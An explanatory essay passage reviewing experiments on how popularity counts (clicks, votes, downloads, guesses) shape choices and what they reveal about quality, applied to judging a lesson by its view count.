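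Diners in a restaurant might still want to eat what others eat. To make this motive unlikely, Fishman, Fishman and Gneezy (2019), in *A tale of two food stands*, studied university students who regularly chose between two adjacent food stands that looked alike. The students had little reason to copy one another for company, and neither stand was easier to notice. Their choices were still consistent with learning from what others chose.

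People also learn from refusals they can see or infer. Bikhchandani and colleagues cite evidence that transplant patients turn down good kidneys because patients ahead of them in the queue did. Employers likewise treat a gap in a CV as a sign that other employers rejected the applicant. Similarly, a viewer who knows a lesson's age can treat a year without views as a sign that people have skipped it.

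### Why the same count means more for a niche item

Tucker and Zhang (2011), in *How Does Popularity Information Affect Choices?*, give the example of a business student who sees 90 people enrolled in "Strategy" and 89 in "Applied Stochastic Discrete Choice Models". The second course is likely to appeal to far fewer students, so its similar enrolment is a stronger sign of good teaching.

The same reasoning applies to videos. Suppose a share m of people have a use for a lesson and the rest always skip it. Those with a use for it behave as in the earlier example, where one person in ten was informed and the uninformed watched 30 per cent of the time. The viewing rates are then 0.37m for a good lesson and 0.27m for a bad one. The table shows what 32 views from 100 exposures would mean for different values of m.

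| Share of people with a use for the lesson | Expected views, good lesson | Expected views, bad lesson | Likelihood ratio of 32 views | Chance the lesson is good, from even odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 37 | 27 | 1.07 | 52% |
| 90% | 33 | 24 | 4.4 | 81% |
| 80% | 30 | 22 | 15.9 | 94% |

The woman would rarely know m exactly. In Tucker and Zhang's model, customers can see roughly how broad a product's appeal is, but the share of people it suits varies from case to case. The first customers have imperfect information about quality, and they are so numerous that chance doesn't affect the total.

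Suppose 27 per cent of a huge audience watched a lesson. Either the lesson is bad and everyone had a use for it, or it is good and only 73 per cent did, since 0.37 × 0.73 is about 0.27. For a broad subject, the woman might think that a lesson is one and a half times as likely to suit everyone as to suit 73 per cent, which makes the likelihood ratio for good against bad 2/3. For a narrow subject, she might think the reverse, which makes the ratio 3/2. Tucker and Zhang prove that when two products are equally popular, customers should always infer that the narrower one is of higher quality, unless the popularity is so high or so low that it reveals the quality by itself.

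An experiment on a website that listed wedding businesses in a New England state tested the effect of showing popularity figures. For two months in 2006, the site showed how many clicks each of 69 bridal shops had received and ranked the shops by clicks. It kept its 51 florists in alphabetical order without click counts. It ranked its 47 caterers by clicks but didn't show the numbers, which helps separate the effect of the numbers from the effect of being near the top of the page.

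Tucker and Zhang treated a business as having narrow appeal if it was in a town of fewer than 50,000 people. The next table shows how many extra clicks a bridal shop gained after the change if its earlier popularity was one standard deviation above average.

| Comparison group | All bridal shops | Small towns | Larger towns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Florists (alphabetical, no counts) | 31 | 67 | 23 |
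| Caterers (ranked, no counts) | 15 | 61 | 9 |

For a popular small-town shop, the 61 extra clicks were about 10 per cent of its clicks over the previous two months. The gain for shops in larger towns, compared with caterers, was too small to rule out chance. The pattern was similar when Tucker and Zhang defined narrow appeal by an unusual business name, a definition that covers mostly different businesses.

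The design is weak because the site assigned treatments to categories, not to individual businesses, and only one category showed counts. Anything else that raised interest in small-town bridal shops that August would have had the same effect. Tucker and Zhang therefore repeated the analysis using only the week before and the week after the change, and the difference between small and larger towns remained. They found no sign that shops had clicked on their own links.

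The experiment is good evidence that people don't simply follow the largest number. It didn't measure how good the shops were, so it can't show whether the brides' inferences were correct. It also doesn't show how many of the earlier clicks came from people who knew anything about the shops.

### Vote counts on science stories

Items with high counts usually also appear near the top of the page. *Disentangling the Effects of Social Signals* (Hogg and Lerman, 2015) separated the effects of count and position in an experiment with 1,708 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each person looked through a list of 100 science stories and recommended those they thought important. Only some groups saw how many earlier participants had recommended each story.

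One group saw the stories in random order without vote counts. Hogg and Lerman used this group's votes to estimate how likely people are to look at each position in the list and how appealing each story is, meaning the probability that someone who sees its title and summary recommends it. They could then predict how many votes a story would get in any position if nobody saw the counts.

Relative to this prediction, stories in the top quarter of the range of vote counts got about twice as many votes as those in the bottom quarter. The equivalent ratio was about three for appeal and four for position, so Hogg and Lerman conclude that vote counts matter about half as much as either. The figure for high counts is rough because only 165 of about 81,000 displays fell in the top quarter of the range.

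Participants also recommended a larger share of the stories they opened when they saw counts, 66 per cent compared with 50 per cent when they didn't. The rate rose for most individual stories, so the increase didn't just come from people opening better ones. Visibility can't explain the increase, because these readers had already found the stories. They may have taken the counts as evidence that a story was important, or they may have wanted to agree with other readers.

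Showing the counts concentrated votes on fewer stories, but made no clear difference to how well votes matched appeal. When the stories with the most recent votes were at the top, the correlation between votes and appeal was 0.77 without counts and 0.79 with them. When everyone saw the same fixed order, it was 0.45 without counts and 0.34 with them, a difference that could be due to chance. The order of the list therefore affected the correlation much more than the counts did. People who saw counts reached a similar result in about 20 per cent less time.

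That result is only as reliable as its measure of appeal, which is based mostly on titles and summaries. A story's appeal correlated at only 0.42 with the share of people who recommended it after opening it.

### When copying improves accuracy

In *Learning Through Imitation* (2026), Agranov, Lopez-Moctezuma and colleagues measured how much people gain from seeing others' choices when the experimenters know the right answer. Their 606 participants guessed whether an urn held mostly red or mostly green balls, always split six to four. In each of a game's 20 rounds, everyone guessed the colour and then saw a ball drawn from the urn. One randomly chosen round paid $20 for a correct guess and $5 for a wrong one.

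In one version, members of a group of eight could see all the balls anyone in the group had drawn. In another, they could also see one another's guesses. The guesses were based on the same balls, so a perfect reasoner would have learned nothing from them. Yet participants who saw the guesses were right about 5 per cent more often.

The reason seems to be that people make mistakes in weighing the evidence, and other people's guesses help correct them. Participants largely ignored the guesses when one colour was far ahead, but relied heavily on them when the draws were nearly even. In those close cases, they chose the colour that was ahead 79 per cent of the time, compared with 73 per cent for people who saw only the balls.

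This benefit differs from the one in the view-count problem, because nobody had information that the others lacked. It suggests that a count could help even a viewer who has read the same reviews as everyone else. The benefit depends on some participants being good at weighing evidence. Agranov and colleagues gave everyone a short reasoning test. About a quarter of the high scorers, compared with 7 per cent of the low scorers, chose the colour with more draws over 90 per cent of the time, whether the evidence was strong or weak.

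In two other versions, participants saw only their own balls. Those who could also see the others' guesses learned faster, and were more accurate by the thirteenth round than people working alone were in the twentieth. But groups of eight did no better than groups of four. When participants could see everyone's balls as well as their guesses, the larger groups were about 10 per cent more accurate. People who can see only one another's choices copy them, so doubling the group adds little independent evidence. Likewise, 24,000 views may be little better evidence of quality than 12,000 if most viewers were following the count.

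Earlier results were less favourable to imitation. Agranov and colleagues cite an experiment by Eyster, Rabin and Weizsäcker in which people chose four at a time and would have done better to ignore those who chose before them. Participants in Cavatorta and colleagues' experiment would also have done better to ignore the count, which left out refusals. In the urn game, people saw guesses for both colours and could change their own every round, so a mistaken majority could correct itself, whereas someone who watches a bad lesson can't take back the view.

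### The same songs in eight separate markets

To find out whether popularity tracks quality, researchers need to know how popular the same items would have become if luck had gone differently. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, tested this by running nine copies of the MusicLab site, eight with download counts and one without. They randomly assigned each of 14,341 visitors, mostly from a website for teenagers, to one copy. All 48 songs started with zero downloads, and each count included only the downloads from its own copy.

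The researchers ran the experiment twice. In the first version, songs appeared with their download counts in a grid, in random positions. In the second, they appeared in a single column with the most downloaded at the top.

In both versions, downloads were more unequal in all eight copies than in the group without counts, and a song's share of downloads varied more between copies than chance alone would produce. To estimate the variation due to chance, Salganik and colleagues repeatedly split the group without counts into random halves and compared the songs' shares of downloads in the two halves. Both the inequality and the variation between copies were greater in the second version.

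The second version changed both the songs' positions and the prominence of the counts, so its results don't show that people trusted the counts more. In an earlier study, Hogg and Lerman found that list order alone could explain much of the inequality and unpredictability that others had attributed to social influence.

Salganik and colleagues measured a song's quality by its share of downloads in the group that saw no download counts. On average, better songs did better. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. Intermediate songs moved furthest in the rankings, while the best songs varied most in their share of downloads. So the woman could reasonably use a chart like this to avoid the worst songs, but not to choose between two in the middle.

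### Do good songs recover?

In *Leading the Herd Astray*, Salganik and Watts (2008) let a popularity ranking of songs form, then inverted it so that the least popular songs appeared to be the most popular. Another set of visitors then chose among the songs. The experiment had 12,207 participants in total.

For most songs, the false popularity became real over time. The market as a whole didn't settle into the inverted order, partly because the best songs recovered. Even so, the inversion weakened the link between a song's appeal and its popularity. People also downloaded fewer songs overall, and some visitors seem to have tried the songs at the top, disliked them and left.

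van de Rijt (2019), in *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes*, gives a condition for a mistake to last. Suppose people choose between songs A and B, and most would choose B if they saw no counts. For A to keep its lead permanently, its share must reach a level at which the next person chooses A with a probability at least as high as that share. If the probability is always lower, A's share keeps falling.

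In his example, only 15 per cent of people would choose A by themselves, but by chance 95 per cent of the first people to choose pick it. Later people compromise between their own preference and the current share, so the next person has a 55 per cent chance of choosing A, halfway between 15 and 95. This lowers A's share, which makes the person after that less likely to choose A, and so on until B leads.

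How long B takes to overtake A depends on how much weight people give their own preference. If A's accidental lead came from the first 100 people, this would happen at about the following points.

| Weight on own preference | People who have chosen when B takes the lead |
|---|---|
| one half | 520 |
| one quarter | 2,700 |
| one tenth | 390,000 |

A's lead is temporary in all three cases, but in the last case most items would lose their audience long before the lead disappeared. The lead can be permanent if people don't compromise. For example, if one person in ten knows that B is better and the rest always choose whichever song is ahead, A's share falls from 95 per cent to 90 and stays there.

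To see which case is closer to real behaviour, van de Rijt reanalysed six earlier experiments in which people saw that others had favoured a worse option. One was Solomon Asch's study from the 1950s, in which participants compared the lengths of lines after hearing several actors give the same wrong answer. Participants gave that answer 37 per cent of the time, but only 9 per cent when one other person gave the right answer. If each participant's answer had been added to those the next participant heard, the right answer would soon have become the most common.

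Influence was also too weak to sustain a mistake in the other experiments. In the music market with the inverted ranking, van de Rijt found that the better songs had regained much of their lost popularity and were still gaining when the experiment ended. He then ran a new experiment with seven choices and more than 200 people for each, and the better option eventually took a stable lead every time.

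This doesn't contradict Salganik and Watts's finding that most songs kept some of their false popularity. A song can regain ground and still finish far from where it started, especially if it is only slightly better than the song that took its place. Hendricks and colleagues report a result that is harder to reconcile with this recovery. In two copies of the original music market, the best song ended up nearly ignored, although visitors to those copies had to scroll down to find it.

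Van de Rijt limits his claim to settings where unpopular options are as easy to find as popular ones and are worth just as much to the person who chooses them. Few platforms meet the first condition. His result therefore supports the idea that people who see all the options will correct a bad start, but it provides little evidence about a video that a site has stopped showing.

### What the experiments reveal about the informed share

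These experiments measure how strongly people respond to a count, but how strongly they should respond depends on the informed share. Of the field studies, only the two restaurant experiments compare people who probably knew the food with people who probably didn't, and neither measures what anyone actually knew. The wedding, science-news and music experiments show that counts influence choices, but not which earlier visitors could judge quality. Laboratory games such as Brunner and Goeree's fix the informed share in advance, but their tasks are artificial.

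The music and science-news studies also can't reveal an expert minority, because they measure quality by what people choose when they see no counts. A lesson on fixing a leaking tap could have an appealing title and useless advice and still score highly, even if every plumber who saw it skipped it. The measure is reasonable for songs, since there is little more to a good song than people liking it. For the tap lesson, researchers would need a separate test of whether it works.

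With such a test, they could show lessons of known quality to large audiences without any counts and estimate the informed share by the subtraction described earlier. Titles would again be the main difficulty. If the share of uninformed people a title attracts typically varies by ten percentage points between lessons, an estimate of a 10 per cent informed share from 20 good and 20 bad lessons would be accurate to within about six points. Narrowing the margin to one point would take more than 600 lessons of each kind.
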